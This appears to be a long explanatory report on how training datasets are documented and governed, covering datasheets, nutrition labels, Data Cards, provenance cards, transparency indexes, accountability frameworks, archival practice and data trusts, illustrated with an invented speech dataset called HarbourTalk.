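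The third version has 17 sections and gives more attention to people like Ana. Curators who reuse a dataset should check that the speakers' original consent covers the new use, and consider asking for fresh consent if it doesn't. The guide also recommends a procedure for removal requests, designed with the speakers' help where possible. For text written by a model, curators should describe the people whose language the model learned from if that information is available, though someone using a commercial chatbot will rarely have it.

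### Labels and cards

Developers comparing many datasets may want something quicker to read. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label modelled on those on food. The prototype has seven modules. Only the first is required, and it covers basics such as the licence, size and share of missing values. People write the descriptions of the columns and the dataset's origins, while software can produce the statistics and charts. Someone other than the dataset's curator can make the label.

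Holland and colleagues built the prototype for tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, so it could describe HarbourTalk's list of speakers but not the audio. One module compares a column with outside data such as a census, which might show that the town's richer districts supplied more volunteers.

Users told the designers that they usually came to a dataset with a particular purpose and wanted to know about problems relevant to it. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version of the label, in which the reader chooses a use and sees warnings about it, coloured to show whether there is a known way to reduce each problem. Someone who wanted to use HarbourTalk for transcribing emergency calls might see a warning that few of the speakers sound distressed. The weakness is that the label covers only the uses its maker thought of.

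The second version also relied more on written answers than on generated statistics, and borrowed many of its questions from datasheets. The Data Nutrition Project, which develops the label, produced a third version in 2022. Its online tool for making labels has 51 questions, according to the blog post *Data Tools*. Writing a label therefore seems to involve answering about as many questions as writing a datasheet, though the label may be quicker to read.

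At Google, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, worked with 12 teams over two years to produce 22 documents and a template covering 31 themes. They recommend breaking each theme into questions at three levels of detail. For age in HarbourTalk, these might be:

- Telescope: does the dataset contain information about age?
- Periscope: did the curators record people's ages, or could someone infer them from the voices?
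- Microscope: why did the curators include this information, and how might it affect the use of the dataset?

Telescope questions are the easiest to answer and are useful for searching, but they tell the reader little. Microscope questions were the hardest for Google's teams, who had to explain decisions that nobody had written down, but the answers helped them judge risks. The teams fill in a Data Card while they build the dataset, and ideally the person who knows most about each part writes it. Data Cards are meant for people who decide whether to use a dataset, including reviewers who may never open it but can consult an expert. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend other kinds of document for the public.

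Hugging Face's dataset card, the description on a dataset's page, is probably the format developers see most often. It combines a few fixed fields, such as language and licence, with free text. McMillan-Major and Bender describe these cards as drawing on both datasheets and data statements. The uploader writes the card and may not be the dataset's curator, which helps explain the wrong licence labels that Mahari and colleagues found on the site.

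### Free text or fixed fields, by hand or by software

| Format | Who writes it | Free text or fixed fields | By hand or generated | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Curator | Free text | By hand | One dataset |
| Data statement | Curator | Mostly free text | By hand | One dataset, with links to its immediate sources |
| Nutrition label | Curator or an outsider with access | Both | Partly generated | One dataset |
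| Google's Data Card | The team behind the dataset | Both | Partly generated | One dataset |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Uploader | Both | Mostly by hand | One dataset or collection |
| Data Provenance Card | Software, using an audit's records | Mostly fixed fields | Generated | Up to hundreds of datasets |

Fixed fields, such as those in a Croissant file, let software search thousands of datasets for a particular licence. But a single consent field would not fit HarbourTalk, because the volunteers agreed and nobody asked the callers. The curator could explain this in free text, though a search might miss the explanation.

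A hosting site can require certain fields to be filled in before it publishes a dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends that sites require a contact person and detailed information about where the data came from. It also gives an example of complete documentation that was wrong. A widely used table of German bank customers, published in 1994, had mistakes in the explanations of eight columns. For example, the code for people who rented their homes was listed as the code for owners. Software could have counted the codes correctly and still shown the wrong meanings. A corrected version came out in 2019.

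Pushkarna and colleagues favour using software to generate facts such as a dataset's size, because it often does this more accurately than people. But software can't detect from the recordings that nobody asked HarbourTalk's callers for permission. Writing documentation by hand doesn't guarantee the careful thought that Gebru and colleagues want, either. Google's teams often copied a finished card from a similar dataset, along with any errors. They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers couldn't tell whether a question was irrelevant or nobody knew the answer.

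The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a common template. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers how to balance detail with flexibility, which parts to require, and whether to combine the templates for datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, wanted clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems and on putting the templates into practice.

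A full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September for a further, possibly final, revision. It plans to submit the revised text to a standards body as a proposed voluntary standard, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Curators could therefore ignore the result, whereas the EU's template for summarising training data is compulsory for the developers it covers.

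### A thousand datasheets for one model

Suppose a developer trains a speech model on 1,000 datasets, including HarbourTalk, and each has an excellent datasheet. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 250 hours, more than six working weeks, and the reader still wouldn't have a description of the combined data. To find out how much of the speech is Scottish, they would have to reconcile one curator's "British English" with another's "en-GB" and a third's "mostly Glasgow". To find out how many datasets used Radio Harbour's archive, they would have to search for every way a curator might have described it.

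Mahari and colleagues ran into this problem in their audit. Their solution, which they call symbolic attribution, works like a bibliography. Each dataset gets a short structured entry with a link to its full documentation, so nobody has to copy a thousand datasheets into one document. The entry has three parts:

- Identifiers: the dataset's name, its paper, the collection it belongs to, and its pages on the main hosting sites.
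- Characteristics: languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format and date.
- Provenance: original sources, creators, licences, and how to credit the authors.

A developer selects the datasets they used, and software combines their entries into a summary called a Data Provenance Card. The developer can then list every dataset with a non-commercial licence, or every one that draws on Reddit, and follow the links for details. Someone who merges two collections can join the two sets of entries instead of starting again.

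If Mahari and colleagues' entry format were adapted for speech, HarbourTalk's entry would name the volunteers and the radio station as sources. The format has no fields for consent or maintenance, so the entry would not show that the callers had never agreed. A reader has to follow the link for both, so symbolic attribution still depends on a good datasheet.

The software also depends on reliable entries, which take most of the labour to produce. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to identify the original sources of the text, and legal experts helped to check and classify the licences. GPT-4 suggested topics from a sample of 100 examples per dataset. A developer who adds a dataset from outside the audit has to do similar work. Some entries are approximate. The date, for instance, is when the dataset's creators published it, so the text may be older but not newer.

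Totals based on the entries can mislead too. Mahari and colleagues kept duplicates where collections overlapped, so adding up the sizes may count some text twice. The entries also don't record how often a developer used each dataset in training. For a model trained on the Common Pile, whose curators repeated some sources, a summary based on file sizes would greatly understate how much of the training text came from those sources. The developer could fix this by adding a column for the number of repetitions, which a curator couldn't fill in.

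## Whether dataset documentation gets written and whether it helps

A Data Provenance Card is only as good as the entries behind it, which depend on curators recording what they did. Hugging Face is a convenient place to check how often they do, because dataset descriptions there are optional.

### How many datasets have a description

Hugging Face had 24,065 datasets on 16 March 2023. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 14,011 of them had a dataset card file, but 6,578 of those files were empty. Only 7,433 datasets, or 31%, had any description. A separate study of the site, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), put the share at 28%.

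The situation was better for a developer choosing a dataset than these figures suggest, because most of the datasets were hardly used. 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and the 31% of datasets with a card accounted for 95%. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 had something in all five sections that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of the never-downloaded datasets with cards.

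Good documentation may attract users, but people may also be more willing to write cards for datasets that are already famous. Yang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a card's usage instructions. They trained a language model to predict downloads from the text of a card, then removed the instructions from cards that had them. The predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. This shows that the model learned to associate instructions with popularity, which is weaker evidence than a change in real downloads.

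Even the fullest cards had little on the dataset's problems. In the top 100, general description took up 36% of the text and the structure of the data another 34%. The section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1%. That section is where HarbourTalk's curators would warn that most of the volunteers were over 60. Hugging Face's research with users found that limitations were the hardest part to write.

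Yang and colleagues detected the sections by looking for exact headings, so they may have missed information that curators put under different headings. They also had five people rate 150 randomly chosen cards on a five-point scale. The general descriptions averaged 2.92, the explanations of how curators had processed the data 1.21, and the guidance on using it 1.14.

Research papers that introduce datasets have similar gaps. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers on computer-vision datasets, in which 36.6% of the papers did not describe the people who labelled the images and only 7.8% gave the labellers' demographics. Of 100 papers introducing datasets with human subjects, five mentioned an ethics review.

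These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Hugging Face has more than 30 times as many datasets as it did in March 2023, going by the Open Data Institute's count of Croissant files, and the newer ones may be better or worse documented. More recent checks have mostly covered whether developers disclose what they trained on. The July 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that few models on Hugging Face come with this information in a form that software can read. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable models that anyone can download. None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. Such an account is possible, since Apertus's developers published one.

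Music is one field where records of training data are patchy. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares music-generating systems using papers, model cards and company documents. In its tables, 43 of 105 rows (41%) carry a code for data that is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. The code groups companies that say they used their own recordings with companies that disclose nothing, though outsiders can't identify the recordings in either case. Several record companies have now settled with or licensed music to AI firms, but Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that such deals don't by themselves establish where all of a system's training data came from.

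### What the largest developers disclose

The most systematic comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. For each indicator, a company gets one point if it has disclosed a particular piece of information about its main model.

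Twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its training data. For example, one is for naming the five largest sources of licensed data, and another is for naming the company's crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Five more cover the properties of the data: its size, its languages, its subject matter, whether anyone outside the company can access it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. Companies earn points only for disclosure, so one that disclosed using pirated material would score as well as one that disclosed a legitimate source.

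Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two people each scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average total score by almost ten points. The table shows the percentage of available points each company earned for the two groups of indicators.

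| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | 92 | 0 |
| Writer | 58 | 40 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 |
| Google | 33 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 17 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 |
| Amazon | 17 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31 | 15 |

Without IBM, both averages would fall considerably, to 25% and 8%. IBM was also the only company to name its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other companies. AI21 Labs explained almost everything about how it got its data but did not disclose how much it had or what languages it was in.

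A company could score 100% without Ana being able to find out whether her forum was among its smaller sources, because most of the questions about sources cover only the top five. Wan and colleagues also give a point to a company that says it lacks the information and names who has it, and they usually give one to a company that explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

The average score across 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because only nine indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the researchers scored a different set of companies. Companies' responses to requests for reports are a clearer sign of growing secrecy. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies asked provided a report, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. One company declined, saying this kind of transparency was unsuitable for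 firms that sell to other businesses, although the three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

### Whether engineers notice more with a datasheet

It is harder to find out whether documentation makes any difference to the people who read it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this in an experiment also published as a journal article in 2021. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students an invented assignment in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat thieves and eventually spot suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them, thinking aloud as they worked.

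Boyd had planted several ethical problems. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people and 71% men, so a model trained on them might misidentify other customers more often. The people photographed also may not have agreed to this use. She randomly chose 11 participants to also receive a datasheet, which acknowledged both facts.

| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
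|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After a direct question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference favoured the datasheet, 64% against 33%, but the groups were very small. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

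Participants' comments give more reason to think the datasheet helped. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement, although three complained about its length. The one who didn't open it was also the only one who never raised a problem. Four participants first raised a problem while reading it. A different participant, who had already called face detection "scary", skipped the answers on confidentiality as irrelevant, then reached the question about effects on the people in the photographs and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The datasheet also helped with an ordinary engineering problem. Another participant learned from it that every face was centred in its picture, which would not be true of footage from a shop.

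The experiment shows less about participants' decisions. They didn't build or sell anything, and Boyd collected little evidence of what they would have done next. Four people considered replacing the dataset, all of whom had the datasheet, but one person without it considered abandoning the project. Participants who noticed the lack of diversity also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. One planned to darken the skin in existing photographs, which would not have produced realistic faces.

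The experiment differed from real workplaces in ways that probably matter. Participants had a short task, few other documents to read and a researcher listening. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias and policing were already on many people's minds. The datasheet was also unusually candid, and vague answers like HarbourTalk's would give a reader much less to react to.

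By the end of the interview, after Boyd had asked directly about legal and ethical issues, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one. A manager who asked the same question before each project might get much of the benefit of a datasheet with much less work. The engineers would still need the datasheet, or something like it, to learn facts they couldn't see in the data, such as whether anyone had consented.

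### Whether writing one makes curators think

Gebru and colleagues hoped that datasheets would also change what curators do, by making them reflect as they answered the questions. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) found less encouraging evidence in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet. The participants did not connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them, and they had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

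This is compatible with Boyd's results. Her participants read someone else's description of unfamiliar data, which pointed out problems, while those interviewed by Heger and colleagues had to find the problems themselves. For example, HarbourTalk's curators could correctly state that the library's booth was open on weekday mornings without realising that this kept most working people out. Heger and colleagues recommend clearer prompts for reflection and guidance on how particular features of a dataset can lead to harm.

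Neither study followed a dataset into a product. A convincing test would give real teams either a full datasheet or the usual short description, then compare which datasets they rejected, what they changed and how well their models worked for different groups. That would take months and require a company willing to let outsiders watch.

### Why so little gets written

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies of how people used them. The obstacles it identifies include weak incentives, too little time and money, poor communication inside organisations, and forms that don't fit how people already work.

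Weak incentives are the most convincing explanation for thin dataset cards. Longjohn and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers have long treated data work as a routine chore. Researchers often refer to datasets by an informal name or cite only the accompanying paper, so a curator may get no credit for maintaining the data. If HarbourTalk's curators spend a week on their datasheet, most of the benefit goes to strangers.

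Many curators also write the documentation too late, when they have forgotten why they made a choice or never knew. Other people make some of the choices. Miceli, Yang and colleagues did fieldwork at two companies that process data for clients and interviewed 30 data workers and computer-vision practitioners. They found that the judgement calls involved in producing training images mostly go unrecorded. If a labelling company told its workers to skip any HarbourTalk clip with a strong accent, for example, the university's curators would see only that some clips have no transcript.

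In interviews by Heger and colleagues, some practitioners struggled to imagine what a stranger would need from their documentation, and more time alone would not solve that problem. Readers notice when documentation falls short. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of their biggest challenges. The interviewers concluded that what exists for public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

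Large developers have another reason not to disclose their training data, which is that disclosure may help someone sue them. Wan and colleagues agree that copyright litigation discourages disclosure, but they don't think it explains everything, since IBM earned every available point for its training data under the same laws. In their view, companies disclose as much as they choose to. That is plausible, but a company that uses mostly licensed or public-domain data risks less by disclosing it. Companies that rely heavily on unlicensed copyrighted material may therefore be the least likely to disclose what they used.

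### What people have tried

Hugging Face's template is the mildest remedy, since curators can ignore it. In the dataset cards that Yang and colleagues examined, curators who included a section usually filled in its suggested subsections, and 14 of the 17 subsections had completion rates above 50%. Those who included the limitations section wrote about 98 words in it on average. Headings therefore seem to get people to write something once they have decided to use the template, but getting them to use it is harder.

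Longjohn and colleagues want hosting sites to require certain fields and to review datasets before publication. Sites disagree about whether reviewing is their job. Zenodo and Mendeley, two popular repositories for research data, regard themselves as infrastructure and don't review what people upload. Reviewers would need expertise in many subjects, so Longjohn and colleagues suggest repositories require a peer-reviewed paper instead, or send datasets to a network of outside experts.

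Conferences can reward researchers for documenting datasets. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, which let researchers earn a prestigious publication for a dataset. In 2025 the organisers began requiring each new dataset to include a machine-readable description in the Croissant format, though the format's provenance fields are optional.

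Scoring companies publicly has had a measurable effect, at least for a while. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of it concerned training data, such as whether the company had paid people to create any. Participation fell the following year, which suggests that the pressure is limited. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little advantage in a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

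Software can reduce the work of writing documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes a tool that prompts data scientists to write documentation as they work, including the ethics sections that people tend to skip. The tool is for documenting models, but the same approach could help dataset curators record their decisions before they forget them.

Other researchers have had language models extract the information from existing documents. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) tested this on 12 scientific papers describing datasets. GPT-3.5's answers were correct about 81% of the time and those of Flan-UL2, an open model, about 69%, though GPT-3.5 was more likely to produce false information that wasn't in the papers. Both models are now old, and current ones should do much better.

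Wan and colleagues built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to help compile the 2025 transparency reports, and compared its findings on six companies with those of their own team. On average, the agent found more than the team on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It did best on how people use a model, where the facts were scattered across many web pages. On how companies had built their models, including the training data, it missed information on up to eight indicators for a single company and found more than the team on at most one. The researchers think this is because those facts require a close reading of a few long documents. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so an expert had to check everything.

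Better models can read long documents more carefully, but they can't recover information that nobody recorded. A model could draft most of HarbourTalk's datasheet from the project's files, including the hours of speech, the recording dates and the wording of the consent form. If the files don't mention whether anyone asked the radio callers for consent, the model has to guess or leave the answer blank. A blank is far more useful than a guess, because the curators can still call the station and ask.

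## Assigning responsibility over a dataset's life

Ana can learn from HarbourTalk's datasheet that nobody asked the radio callers for consent, but not who decided to include the calls anyway, whether anyone argued against it, or who must answer her if she complains. The datasheet format that Gebru and colleagues designed includes a maintainer and a contact address, but listing them doesn't oblige anyone to explain or change a decision.

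Hutchinson and colleagues at Google proposed a framework in 2021 to make dataset builders more accountable. It deals mainly with explaining, the first of the three parts of accountability, and less with questioning and imposing consequences. It produces the records that a forum such as a review board would need, but it doesn't create the forum.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that datasets are a kind of infrastructure, like the networks and data centres behind a website. People build on infrastructure, forget about it and notice it again when it breaks. Models get the credit, and it is easier to find money to build a dataset than to repair one. Hutchinson and colleagues borrow practices from software engineers, who have had similar problems with their own infrastructure. They split the work into stages, give each stage an owner and have the owner record what was decided and why. Naming an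 owner for each stage also makes it harder for a developer to blame a biased model on "the data", as though nobody had chosen it.

### One dataset, five documents

The five stages are requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance, and each has its own document. Teams can move back and forth between stages, because a failed test may show that the requirements were wrong. Suppose the university had followed the framework before it recorded anyone for HarbourTalk.

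HarbourTalk would have begun with a requirements specification, which covers who, if anyone, needs the data, what they need it for, and what properties it must have. The roles are a requirements owner, the stakeholders the owner consults, and a reviewer. The template also has space for unintended uses, how the owner settled conflicts between stakeholders, and signatures. HarbourTalk's owner writes that the recordings must support transcription software that works about equally well for adults of all ages, and that every speaker must have agreed to take part. At this stage a reviewer can challenge the dataset's purpose, or ask why the owner consulted the library but not the dockers' union. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that stakeholders may write requirements to fit data they already have. If Radio Harbour had already offered its archive, the owner might have been tempted to leave out the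 consent requirement.

The design document sets out how the team will meet the requirements, whether an existing dataset would do instead, and what trade-offs and assumptions the team is making. It involves a design owner, subject experts and a reviewer. The owner proposes a recording booth in the library, open on weekday mornings, and 90 hours of old phone-in calls to add younger voices. A linguist points out that the booth's hours exclude most people with jobs, but the library can't staff it in the evenings, so the hours stay the same. The reviewer rejects the calls because the specification requires consent. The team could go back and weaken that requirement, but somebody would have to sign the change. Instead, the station broadcasts an appeal to former callers, and the team uses calls only from those who agree, including Ana.

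While the team collects and labels the recordings, it keeps an implementation diary of how it carried out the design, why it did so that way and what went wrong. The implementation owner and the people who create and label the data contribute to it. Hutchinson and colleagues compare the entries to the comments programmers leave in their code and suggest that a team could use its issue tracker to block each decision until someone has justified it. If the labelling company tells its workers to skip clips with strong accents, a diary entry lets a reviewer ask who approved the instruction and have it reversed.

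*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) shows why such entries are useful. It discloses that a bug in the team's software filtered the dataset's computer code down to programs under GPL licences. Without this disclosure, a user who noticed that programs under other licences were missing might have thought they were excluded deliberately.

The testing report addresses whether people should use the dataset, whether it meets its requirements and whether it could do unforeseen harm. A data scientist checks it against each requirement, ideally with a clear pass or fail. An adversarial tester looks for harms that nobody listed, much as an attacker looks for weaknesses in a computer system. In HarbourTalk's case, the data scientist trains a transcription model and finds that it gets 8% of words wrong for speakers over 60 and 19% for those under 30, which fails the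 requirement on age. The adversarial tester identifies Ana because she mentions her street while talking about kingfishers. A reviewer can use these findings to challenge the decision to publish. The template also lists the requirements that nobody tested, with a reason for each, so the team can't skip a difficult one without explaining why.

The last document, the maintenance plan, covers how the team will detect outdated data, correct errors and make changes by hand. Its roles are a maintainer, a funder, people who report errors, and a "data contester", who objects to something in the dataset. HarbourTalk's plan names the library's data desk as maintainer and commits the university to paying for maintenance until 2030, so a reviewer can ask who will pay after that. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team shouldn't create a dataset if it can't fund the maintenance and can't accept the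 risks of neglecting it.

If Ana changes her mind after publication, the data desk can delete her call from its own copy but not from anyone else's. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore recommend tight control over sharing whenever people need to be able to contest the data. *HABIT* (2026) describes a video dataset for training robots that is shared without such control. Its makers promise to remove a participant's recordings from their own copies within 14 business days and to leave them out of later releases, but their consent form warns that they cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

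### Reviews, audits and money

People need to read the documents and act on them. Hutchinson and colleagues want reviews at every stage, including the two before data collection, when changes are easiest to make. In an internal audit, which is additional to these reviews, the auditors decide what to examine, gather the documents, and compare them with the organisation's policies and commitments. They can't do this if nobody wrote down what the dataset was supposed to be. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), a study of the software that cars use to recognise their surroundings, makes the same point about vague data specifications.

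After a failure, the team holds a postmortem. If an app trained on HarbourTalk kept misrecognising teenagers' speech, the team would check the documents to see whether the requirements covered only adults, the design didn't meet the requirements, or someone published the dataset despite a failed test. In a premortem, the team imagines such a failure in advance and looks for gaps in the requirements.

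Maintenance funding has to last long enough for problems to emerge. Researchers identified some problems with ImageNet only in 2019, about ten years after its creation. Hutchinson and colleagues also want the budget to cover "technical debt", the later cost of shortcuts a team took to finish quickly.

### Who has used the framework

No organisation seems to have published an account of using all five documents, so there is no good evidence on whether they prevent errors or harm. Companies may use similar documents without saying so. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for more research on the costs and benefits.

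The framework has had some influence on advice and research. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, adapt its cycle and roles into guidance for people who build datasets. They recommend keeping private documentation for auditors and a less detailed public version for users. Many curators leave the documents until last, which would defeat the purpose of a design review.

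Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 curators and sorted their difficulties by the framework's stages. The answers suggest where the framework would be hard to apply. Companies that supply data workers may refuse to reveal who the workers are, and one curator couldn't get exact pay figures because they were confidential. An implementation owner without this information would have to leave part of the diary blank. Curators also couldn't find out who was using their datasets, so a maintainer wouldn't know whom to tell about a correction.

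The closest parallel in industry is ISO/PAS 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset lifecycle, which runs from requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. If a car has to drive at night, for example, the dataset requirements must include night-time scenes, and someone must check that the dataset contains them. The standard suggests that organisations will accept this much procedure when a mistake could kill someone. It doesn't show that carmakers adopted the Google team's proposal, since safety engineers have long worked in similar stages.

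### Lessons from archives, and the archivists' reply

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) look to the much older profession of archiving for a model of data collection. Archives decide what to collect before they look at what is available. At the Hoover Archives in California, a mission statement sets the subject and a collection policy sets out what to look for and where. Archivists then appraise each group of documents and may discard individual items for privacy reasons. Committees are responsible for the mission statement and collection policy, professional staff are responsible for appraising and discarding, and they record their decisions.

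Jo and Gebru apply the idea of a mission statement to WebText, the dataset OpenAI built for its language model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. To be included, a link needed at least three more upvotes than downvotes. A mission statement would have made clear that there was almost no selection beyond this threshold. A team that wanted to represent American English more broadly would have had to seek out people who seldom write online, perhaps by recording interviews in rural areas.

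Archivists also answer to people other than their employer. Many belong to professional bodies with codes of ethics, and panels review alleged violations case by case. A member who breaks the code could be expelled, which gives archivists a reason to resist pressure from an employer to break it. Jo and Gebru recommend similar bodies for full-time data collectors. Such a panel could punish the person who put Ana's call in a dataset, but it would need a separate power to have the call removed. Jo and Gebru also acknowledge that careful selection is expensive for large datasets and gives the selectors a lot of influence.

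Archivists have replied that the comparison leaves out the central idea of their field, which is that people must interpret records in the context of their creation. Archivists call this idea provenance, while in machine learning the word usually means a trail from an item back to its source. Traditionally, an archive keeps one creator's records together, in the order the creator left them, and separate from anyone else's.

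More recent archival thinking treats the surrounding society as part of a record's provenance. For example, the provenance of a fur trader's birchbark journal from 1802–03 includes the Aboriginal communities that wrote on birchbark, the family that kept the journal and the editors who published it in 1999, as well as the trader and his company. By this standard, even a FineWeb entry with a correct web address has lost much of its provenance, because it separates Ana's page from the rest of the forum and the people she was writing for.

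Nobody could apply the traditional rules to a web crawl, because curators build datasets by mixing and reordering other people's records. More practically, archivists would count labellers, the people a record describes and their communities as creators, along with the copyright owner. They also regard documentation as an aid to interpretation that needs trained staff, so a completed form would not settle what the data means or who may object to it.

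### Contracts that travel with the data

BigScience, a year-long project that began in May 2021, brought together more than a thousand researchers to train a language model called BLOOM. Its governance group needed rules for data from many countries and owners. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, propose a structure with six kinds of participant:

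- Rights holders, such as Ana, decide whether to share their material.
- Providers, such as a newspaper or a radio station, bring the material in.
- Hosts store it and control access.
- Modelers, whom other parts of the field call developers, train on it.
- A stewardship organisation supplies standard contracts and a place to discuss problems.
- Helpers, including lawyers and advocacy groups, advise on rights and regulations.

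Each contract must pass on the restrictions in the one before it. If Ana finds her private information in a host's data and never explicitly agreed to its use, she can object to the host, which must remove it. Developers may not pass copies on, and a host can require them to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period, so that the removal reaches their copies too. Jernite and colleagues want hosts in many parts of the world so that the person objecting and the host share a legal system. But Ana hasn't signed any of these contracts, so if the host ignored her, she might still have to rely on privacy or copyright law.

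BigScience put part of this design into practice for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte dataset behind BLOOM. The project made agreements with data holders and restricted access to some of the data. According to *BLOOM* (2022), it could distribute only 223 of the 498 components because of licences, privacy risks and those agreements. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a tool that lets people search the text, trace a passage to its origin and flag possible violations of privacy or intellectual property.

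The agreements could cover only some of the text. Laurençon and colleagues report that 62% of ROOTS came from sources that participants had chosen and documented, including websites whose pages the project took from Common Crawl. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a general web crawl, which the project included partly to keep BLOOM comparable with earlier models. No project could negotiate with every site in a crawl. Deleting a passage from ROOTS also doesn't change BLOOM, because the model has already been trained.

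### Trusts and community control

In a data trust, an independent trustee manages data on behalf of other people. If HarbourTalk's speakers put their recordings in a trust, they could ask the trustee to refuse a voice-cloning company access to them, and the trust's terms would determine whether the trustee had to agree. Jo and Gebru compare data trusts to library consortia, which save their members money but have drawn criticism for bureaucracy and for giving some members more power than others. When they wrote in 2019, the Open Data Institute was still working out what its data trusts should do.

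Mukurtu is software that lets Indigenous communities store their material, describe it in their own words, mark what is sensitive, and decide who may see or circulate it. A community can therefore refuse access before a developer has a copy, which open licences don't allow. Jernite and colleagues note that some Indigenous communities worry about others exploiting knowledge they share on Wikipedia. Jernite and colleagues' structure lets providers use a custom licence instead of an open one.

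Many datasets have a simple way to handle removal requests. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists the text datasets OSCAR and ParaCrawl, which give a contact address for requests, and BigCode, a project that collects computer code and handles requests through an automated process.

| Arrangement | Who can object | To whom | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson framework | Reviewers during the work, anyone affected afterwards | The owner of the stage, then the maintainer | The organisation decides whether to change or remove data |
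| Archivists' ethics panel | Someone who alleges a breach of the code | The professional body | The archivist may lose membership, but the data may stay |
| BigScience structure | A rights holder | The host | The host must remove the item, and developers must update their copies if their contracts require it |
| Data trust | The people whose data it holds | The trustee | Depends on the trust's terms |
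| Community archive | Members of the community | The community | It can restrict access before anyone trains on the material |
| Removal address | Anyone who finds their data | The curator | The curator may delete the item from the hosted copy |

### Objections to the framework

Hutchinson and colleagues wrote mainly for an organisation that controls a dataset from first idea to deletion. Their template includes a question about whether to share the data with other teams at Google. Much training data has no such owner. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced real-world driving datasets. Maintenance falls almost entirely on the original creators and lapses when students graduate or grants end, so a maintenance plan that names a student is of little use once that student has left.

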